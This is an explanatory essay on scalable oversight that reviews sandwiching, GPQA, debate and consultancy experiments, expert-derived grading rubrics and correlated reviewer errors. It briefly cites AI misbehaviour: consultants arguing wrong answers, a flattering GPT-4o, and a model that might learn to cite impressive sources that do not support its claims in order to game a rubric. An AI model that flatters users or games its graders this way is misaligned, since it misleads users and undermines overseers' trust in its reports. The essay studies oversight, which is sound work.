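Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether people can carry out such checks reliably. They ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the questioner had no fixed checks or threshold to follow, so the results provide little evidence about the guarantee. In earlier experiments that they cite, each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

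## Science questions outside the judge's field: web search, one adviser and debate

Non-experts can't check the answers to many scientific questions by trying out a program or redoing a calculation. Suppose a historian reads an AI system's explanation of why a chemical reaction produced so little of the intended product. Repeating the reaction would take a laboratory and the skill to use one. She can instead search the web, question the AI system further, or have a second system argue against the first.

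### Novices below the model, specialists above it

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching, a way to test such methods that Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it or train it further, but they may not ask specialists or read what specialists have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, specialists score the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors then check the advice.

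Researchers want to find out, while doctors can still check the results, which methods of supervision work without an expert's help. If a model outperformed every doctor, nobody could do that checking.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. The questions came with an answer key, so no specialists took part, and the participants could only chat with the model. Four people answered 100 multiple-choice questions with its help and then 100 others without it. The questions came from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice exams for school, university and professional students. The participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If experts would score 90%, the usual estimate, the model's help closed a little over half of the gap between the participants and experts.

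Participants tested the model by asking it for definitions before asking for an answer, and by putting each answer option to it in a fresh conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a more capable system would not. But their accuracy hardly improved between the first half of the questions and the second.

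The participants' confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy did. On 84 questions, their pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but the pooled answer was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant who scored 84% without help. This was reasonable, since that person was hardly a non-expert on these questions, but it removed someone the model might not have helped at all.

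### Half an hour with the whole web

Those participants could not search the web when they worked alone. David Rein and colleagues allowed web searches when they built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted errors that the specialists identified afterwards.

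The non-experts saw the correct answer alongside three others and mostly failed to recognize it.

An example question in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* suggests why. A chemist complains that her compounds are on top of each other, and the reader has to say what she probably means. The answer is that they have similar polarities. Chemists often separate a mixture by letting a liquid carry it up a coated plate, and compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance, so their spots overlap. Someone who thinks of the plate can look up the rest in a minute, but the complaint contains no useful search term. Bowman notes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that GPQA questions generally depend on both difficult concepts and tradecraft that people rarely write down.

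These questions are no longer hard for AI systems. GPT-4 with web search scored 39% when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The top score in Vals AI's table was 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

These scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the human figures of 34% and 65% are for the full set. For the subset, Rein and colleagues kept questions that the specialists had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. A model's 96% on Diamond is therefore not directly comparable with the specialists' 65%, although it leaves specialists little room to do better.

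If a model outscores specialists on GPQA, they can no longer serve as the upper layer of the sandwich, though the answer key still can. A non-expert who copied every answer from GPT-6 Astra would get about 191 of the 198 questions right, far more than she would by using her own judgement. Her judgement could raise that score only on the seven or so questions the model gets wrong, and she would have to identify them first. Researchers who want to test whether people can recognize bad advice therefore have to supply bad advice themselves.

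### An adviser that always has an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, designed so that almost all the AI advice was wrong. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People typed an answer or declined to give one. Some could consult the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong, probably because few people had written about such details online. In the later experiments, participants saw recordings of its answers.

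In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing if they declined.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Declined, no AI, paid for accuracy | Declined, AI available, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
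| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. Access to the AI was assigned at random, so the two groups should have known about equally many answers, and some people with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

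Payment made people consult the AI somewhat less and raised their accuracy, but only to between 14% and 17%. At the rates in the third experiment, someone with access to the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it. Both would have done better by declining every question.

The experiments don't measure how well people judge scientific advice. People can see the colour of a football shirt without training, so the participants lacked a memory rather than a category they would have had to learn. The experiments also don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions and the model to produce errors. Three stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on one of them. If advice is right 96% of the time, it is sensible to follow it instead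 of saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right.

The experiments show that many people decide whether they know enough partly by whether they have an answer in front of them. This is a problem for the historian, because when she can't assess an explanation, her best response may be to say so. The AI's answers, like the written explanations of Spanish translations, gave people a verdict but no way to check it.

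### One adviser or two

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

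Consultancy is a deliberately harsh test. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call it a worst-case version of RLHF (training on human ratings). The consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary assistant would rarely do.

In one experiment, each question was about a science-fiction story that the advisers had read and the judge had not, which made the judge a non-expert. The advisers, many of them from New York University's student debating team, could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates, after seeing an average of only 3.5% of the story, and in 74% of consultancies, after seeing an average of 5.8%.

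When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human adviser did.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used stories that the judges could not read, but selected the AI advisers' most persuasive arguments. This time debate helped human judges. In tests with an AI judge, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate when it heard from only one adviser and more accurate when it heard a debate. Persuasive skill is therefore more dangerous in a single adviser than in a debate, at least on questions that a quotation can settle.

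| Experiment with human judges | What the judge lacked | Without advice | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | The story | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI advisers | Knowledge of the topic | 51.3% before one adviser, 41.3% before debate | 48.8% | 57.6% |

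The experiment in the last row differs most from the others. Its judges assessed claims about science and technology, with no hidden text to learn about, and they started with opinions.

### Debates about mirror life and Concorde

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that they thought most people would know little about. These included mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They wrote a true and a false general belief about each topic. For supersonic aircraft, the true belief is that they exist, and the false belief is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific claims. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic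 passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim is that it only funded research and then lost interest.

Participants first chose a general belief and a specific claim, and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments, although the reported group sizes add up to 493.

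After a debate about the claim, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people. Only the rise after debate was statistically significant.

Guessing between two claims gives 50%, so the debate group started below chance, at 41.3%, and finished modestly above it. With 92 people, the true figure after debate could plausibly be from about 47% to 67%, so the result does not show that people who read a debate do better than chance. The starting score was low partly because of how the study was designed. The researchers wanted about half of each group to hold the false general belief, removed some responses at random where necessary, and wrote false claims that would appeal to people who held that belief. The starting score is therefore a poor measure of what the public knows. The consultancy group also had an easier start, since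 48 of its 80 members held the true general belief, compared with 47 of 92 in the debate group.

The changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the final score. Among people who read a debate, 19 of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. A single adviser changed minds about equally in both directions, with 16 of 39 people going from wrong to right and 18 of 41 going from right to wrong. People seem to have followed the single adviser whether it was right or wrong, while those who read a debate could to some extent tell which side was right. Yet average confidence rose more with the single adviser, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with the debate, from 58 to 68.

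Debate did not fully overcome mistaken general beliefs. Among people who held such a belief, it raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance. Rahman and colleagues similarly report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that debates about COVID-19 led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser did, but that the benefits were greatest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus.

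Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judge a different claim about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it, and the second figure was not significantly better than chance. The researchers rely on its closeness to the 57.6% accuracy of people who judged the same claim they had read about. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, so the experiment leaves open whether people learned about the topic or only about one claim.

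The reference judgement is also weak, because no specialist checked the pairs, although the researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA. The claims also depend mostly on facts that anyone could understand. Someone who has never heard of Concorde needs no training to grasp that it carried passengers. The judges therefore mostly lacked information, like someone who hasn't read a story, rather than the training a chemist uses to interpret overlapping spots.

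### Three votes

Combining judgements gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues took people from three of the experiments who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three after the fact, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

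Some improvement is what arithmetic predicts. If each of three judges is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 61% for *p* = 0.576, the accuracy of single judges after a debate, and 37% for *p* = 0.413, their accuracy beforehand. Voting therefore makes a group more accurate than its members if they are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time. Real judges who have read the same debate will not be fully independent, since the same misleading argument can fool all three.

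The 65.3% is an average of very different groups. Weighted voting was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members started with the true general belief, and 44.4% of the time where most started with the false one. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of group she has assembled can't tell which figure applies.

In another of the experiments, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

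### When the judge is also an AI system

Developers would like weaker AI systems to do some of this judging, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

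Discussion could make panels of AI judges less accurate. When the researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and made them agree on an answer, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a more specific account of when an opponent is useful. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. A critic, the same model that had answered, could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers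 equal weight. In two of those three, most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that an objection helps if it is usually sound and the judge checks it. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique achieved nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

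### What an opponent points to

An opponent helps a non-expert judge mainly by showing her what to check. Suppose one adviser claims that the captain in a story turned back because he was short of fuel, and quotes him saying so. The judge can confirm the quotation, but she cannot know that two pages later the captain admits he was lying. An opponent who has read the story can quote the admission, which the judge can understand without any special skill.

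The mistakes in the experiment by Michael and colleagues fit this account. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but they chose which passages to reveal, and the judge had to work out what was missing by asking questions about a story she had not read.

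A claim is also more likely to be true if a competent opponent has every reason to attack it but doesn't. The judge has to wait for the opponent's reply to find this out. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Some wrong decisions resulted from the honest debater's mistakes. In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. More capable debaters should make this mistake less often, but they would also be better at defending false answers. The researchers could not rule out that their judges did well partly because the dishonest debaters missed their best strategies.

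More skilled debaters may not help a judge who can't tell which kind of problem a question is about. Suppose the historian has to judge a debate about the chemist's complaint. One adviser explains that compounds of similar polarity leave overlapping spots on a plate. The other explains that compounds with similar boiling points are hard to separate by distillation. She can confirm online that both statements are true, but she still needs to know which problem chemists describe in the words of the complaint, and both advisers will sound sure.

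Another round might still settle the dispute if one adviser can find a laboratory manual that uses the phrase, since the judge would again only have to read a quotation. GPQA was designed to contain questions for which such help is scarce. Bowman presented the set as a harder test for debate for that reason. He expected full trials with AI debaters to wait until models were good enough at the questions, which they now are. He also asked what happens when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge.

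Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge in that position would at least report being unsure, but their own judges were sometimes overconfident. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Confidence was still somewhat useful in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Of the people who read a debate and then judged the same claim, 61.3% were right. Among those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but accepting only their verdicts would have meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

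## Judging sources: consulting experts and writing down their standards

A historian who can't settle a dispute about chemistry could ask a chemist, but AI systems produce far more answers than specialists have time to read. Specialists could instead explain once how they judge a kind of work, and an AI system could apply their standards to every new answer. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried this on AI answers about the news.

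Suppose a reader asks an AI system about a border dispute, and the answer cites a treaty, a newspaper, a consultancy's blog and a news site controlled by one of the governments involved. Someone who works in foreign policy would trust these sources to very different degrees, but another reader may not recognize that some are more reliable than others.

### From interviews to a rubric

The researchers interviewed senior people from fields such as intelligence analysis, journalism and law. They showed the interviewees actual AI answers and asked which details had influenced their judgement and what would have changed it. The one-minute instruction sheet for chick sexing came from a similar exercise.

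A small group then turned the interviews into written standards and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently. The standards sort each source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. They also flag state-controlled outlets such as RT, but not publicly funded broadcasters that are editorially independent, such as the BBC. A formula combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

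Two experts who had not helped write the standards labelled sources separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. On a test set of about 150 sources, the two experts' agreement was 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control, on a measure similar to kappa. The researchers used other labelled sources to adjust an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels well. On the test set, its labels matched the experts' 79% of the time for source type and 97% of the time for state control.

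The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics. Each agent got a minimal task description and some example answers with their citations, but no expert labels, and revised its rubric once.

| Agreement with the experts | Judge with expert standards | Codex's own rubric | Claude Code's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sources (rank correlation) | .76 | .59 | .27 |
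| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | .79 | .30 | .03 |
| Order of whole answers (rank correlation) | .37 | .16 | .14 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

Goldfarb and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it favours the expert-guided judge in two ways. They tuned that judge on expert labels that the agents never saw, so the labels may explain as much of the gap as the written standards do. The experts' categories also defined what counted as a bad source, so an agent with a different but reasonable definition would have scored poorly. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind.

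Even the expert-guided judge was much worse at ranking whole answers than single sources. A reader could use it to find a link to distrust, but it would help her much less in deciding which of two answers had better sources overall.

### What a borrowed category leaves out

An AI judge applies the experts' categories for the reader, so she doesn't have to learn them as she would with the chick-sexing sheet. She finds out that one of her four links leads to a state-controlled outlet, and can look up who owns it if she doubts this.

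Standards borrowed from experts can also correct a reader's mistaken assumptions. The same project's standards for political neutrality allow an answer to argue for one side if the user asked for that side's case. A reader who thought neutrality always meant balance would have marked that answer down.

But the reader can't tell from a score whether the standards are complete. An AI system could cite a treaty for something that isn't in it and still get a high score for its sources. The researchers planned a separate standard for factual accuracy but had not finished testing it. If a developer trained a model on the source score alone, the model might learn to cite impressive documents whether or not they supported its claims.

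The six types may also fail to cover new kinds of output. Suppose an answer cites a summary that another AI system compiled from treaties, blogs and newspapers. The summary fits none of the types well, but a judge built to choose among them may still pick one. An expert would probably notice the poor fit, while someone who had only borrowed the types might not. Goldfarb and colleagues say developers would need new experts and new standards for a new subject such as medicine.

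They also do not show whether another equally qualified panel would have written different standards. When the experts disagreed about a source, the researchers chose a single label, so a reader who sees that label cannot tell that the experts disagreed.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Somebody also has to choose the experts who write the rubric. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice who cannot assess a subject could be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. It lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is more or less useful when the advisers are AI systems.

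A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman put much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without being right. Such replies are almost no evidence when they come from AI advisers, since most current systems answer any objection quickly and fluently. The novice can still sometimes tell whether a reply deals with the objection.

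Agreement from other experts counts only if they are to some extent independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time endorses it. This multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which raises its probability to 80%. The endorsement of a second adviser multiplies the odds again, by

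P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)

If the second adviser is equally reliable and independent, this ratio is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If the second adviser always copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the odds do not change. They also do not change if he follows the first only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether the first is right or wrong. Asking the same AI model in a second conversation differs somewhat from consulting a guru's follower, because the answer may vary, but an error the model learned in training will tend to appear in both conversations.

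The nearest thing an AI system has to a credential is a test score or an outside evaluator's report. A high score on chemistry exam questions is good evidence that the system can answer similar questions, but a historian with a chemistry question may not know whether her question is similar.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI adviser earns no fee, but its developer gains when users are pleased, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows how this can affect the advice. Most commercial AI advisers come from companies with this interest, so knowing about it rarely helps a novice choose between them.

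Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something other people don't.

A track record is much easier to assemble for an AI system than for a person. Someone can give the system hundreds of old questions whose answers are now known and have the results within hours. But the system may have learned those answers in training, and the developer may soon replace it with a version whose record is unknown. For work such as legal briefs, where results are weak evidence of quality, there may be no useful record to collect.

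### Judging people who know more than you do

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people who know something about a subject can judge those who know less than they do more reliably than those who know more. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their scheme, calls judgements that draw on knowledge of the subject "down-directional". A little knowledge may therefore help someone choose between experts less than they might expect.

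Chess shows why this is plausible. A club player can easily rank beginners because he sees their mistakes. When he watches two grandmasters, both make moves he would not have found, and he can't tell which are weak. To rank them, he would do better to look up their results. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of research on how people assess expertise, similarly finds that most people fail to recognize the very best performers and ideas because their own expertise is flawed.

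An overseer's knowledge may therefore become less useful as AI systems improve. A programmer who could easily rank two weak coding models may be unable to tell two strong ones apart, even though one makes serious mistakes that the other avoids.

People who don't know a subject can also judge its experts by their conduct, reputation and apparent interests. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for Australian parliamentarians, explains that this helps people decide whom to believe when they can't judge the claims themselves. They don't need to know more than the expert to do this, but appearances can mislead them.

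A client may also consult the wrong kind of expert. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, whose pastures were radioactive after the Chernobyl accident. Government scientists treated the problem as one of isotopes, soils and vegetation, and overlooked what the farmers knew about managing sheep on those hills. The sociologists conclude that neither lay people nor experts can always tell which expertise a question needs. They would leave that decision to specialists in the field working with social scientists who study expertise. Few companies could assemble such a group to review a contract.

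A simpler approach is to ask how an adviser learned. The forum post *Why and how to assess expertise* recommends checking whether people process information as an expert would, work with relevant information, get useful feedback, and have spent enough time doing all this. In one of its examples, the better choice is a piano teacher who times how quickly pupils recognize a chord and adjusts her lessons accordingly, rather than a more accomplished pianist who simply observes that his pupils improve over the years. The advice is based on the author's experience of hiring, and it probably works better for people than for AI systems, which can describe an excellent method without using it.

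### Experts with interests of their own

A real expert may still mislead people if they have a reason to. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero (2016) separates four questions: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincerely giving the truest answer they can, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A credential mostly helps with the first two. The company owner may be sure her lawyer knows contract law and still wonder whether the clause needs another five hours of work.

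Many writers recommend that experts disclose their interests. Guerrero thinks this often achieves little, because clients already know that lawyers, mechanics and salespeople profit from their own advice. If every available expert has the same interest, disclosure doesn't help the client choose between them.

Giving experts a stake in being right can be more effective. In one of Guerrero's examples, the officials responsible for protecting a Chinese airline's computers from the millennium bug were flying on one of its planes when the year 2000 began. Such arrangements work only when a non-expert can observe the result, and they can reward the wrong thing. Some executives whose pay depended on the share price committed fraud to raise it. Training an AI system on users' approval carries a similar risk.

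Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts, with their credentials, past successes and any record of dishonesty. A court or journalist could draw names from it at random, which would keep anyone from picking a friendly expert and show how expert opinion is divided. No such database exists for most purposes, but an overseer can apply the same principle. If an AI system drafted the clause, it should not also choose the lawyer who reviews it or summarize the clause for her.

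### Second opinions

If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time (3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Unanimity is misleading for the same reason. On a yes-or-no question, the three independent reviewers all agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time. Reviewers who share every error always agree, but are right only 80% of the time. An overseer who sees three matching verdicts can't tell which group she has consulted, and the group that always agrees may well seem more trustworthy.

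In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mistakes of people and AI models overlap. They collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would therefore have scored 78.0%.

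The errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies. A person therefore gave a more independent second opinion than another AI model did, though still far from a fully independent one. The researchers chose tasks on which models often failed, so these figures may not hold for easier tasks.

Much of this independence disappeared when people had AI help. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, but groups who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to conditions at random, but the drop is large. An overseer who wants a second opinion should probably get it before the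 reviewer sees the AI's answer.

### When to refer

One rule for using an expert is to consult two reviewers separately and refer the output only if they disagree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the expert is right 95% of the time:

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Share referred to the expert | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 32% | 94.4% |
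| 0.41 (as for people and a model) | 19% | 88.5% |
| 0.60 (as for two models) | 13% | 85.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 0% | 80% |

An overseer who uses independent reviewers is nearly as accurate as the expert while using about a third of the expert's time. If she uses two similar AI models instead, she refers fewer cases to the expert, but only because the models agree on more of their mistakes.

The rule treats every mistake as equally costly. In practice, it makes sense to refer an output when

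*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a serious flaw, *s* is the share of such flaws the expert would catch, *L* is the loss if the flaw gets through, and *C* is the cost of the referral, including any delay. Suppose a lawyer would charge the company owner $600 and would catch 90% of serious flaws, and a bad indemnification clause would cost her $50,000. The review is worth paying for if the chance of a serious flaw is above 1.3%. If the most she could lose were $500, it would never be worth the fee.

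The owner can therefore often decide whether to refer the clause without being able to judge it. She does need a rough idea of how much she could lose, which may be hard to estimate. If the indemnity has no cap, she could lose far more than $50,000, and she may not know that the cap is missing.

An overseer with many outputs and a small budget also has to decide which ones to send to experts. Stated confidence is only a modest guide. In the study by Shi and colleagues, when a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, Sonnet had stated lower confidence in the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, at 64%.

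The researchers tested rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Referring questions to a real specialist should work better, because the people in the study were no more accurate than the models, and switching to their answers often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

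An overseer can also send the expert a random sample that includes outputs she was sure about. If 5 of 50 are flawed, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 22%, which gives her a rough value for *p*. The sample also includes flaws she had no reason to suspect, which she would miss if she sent only the outputs that worried her.
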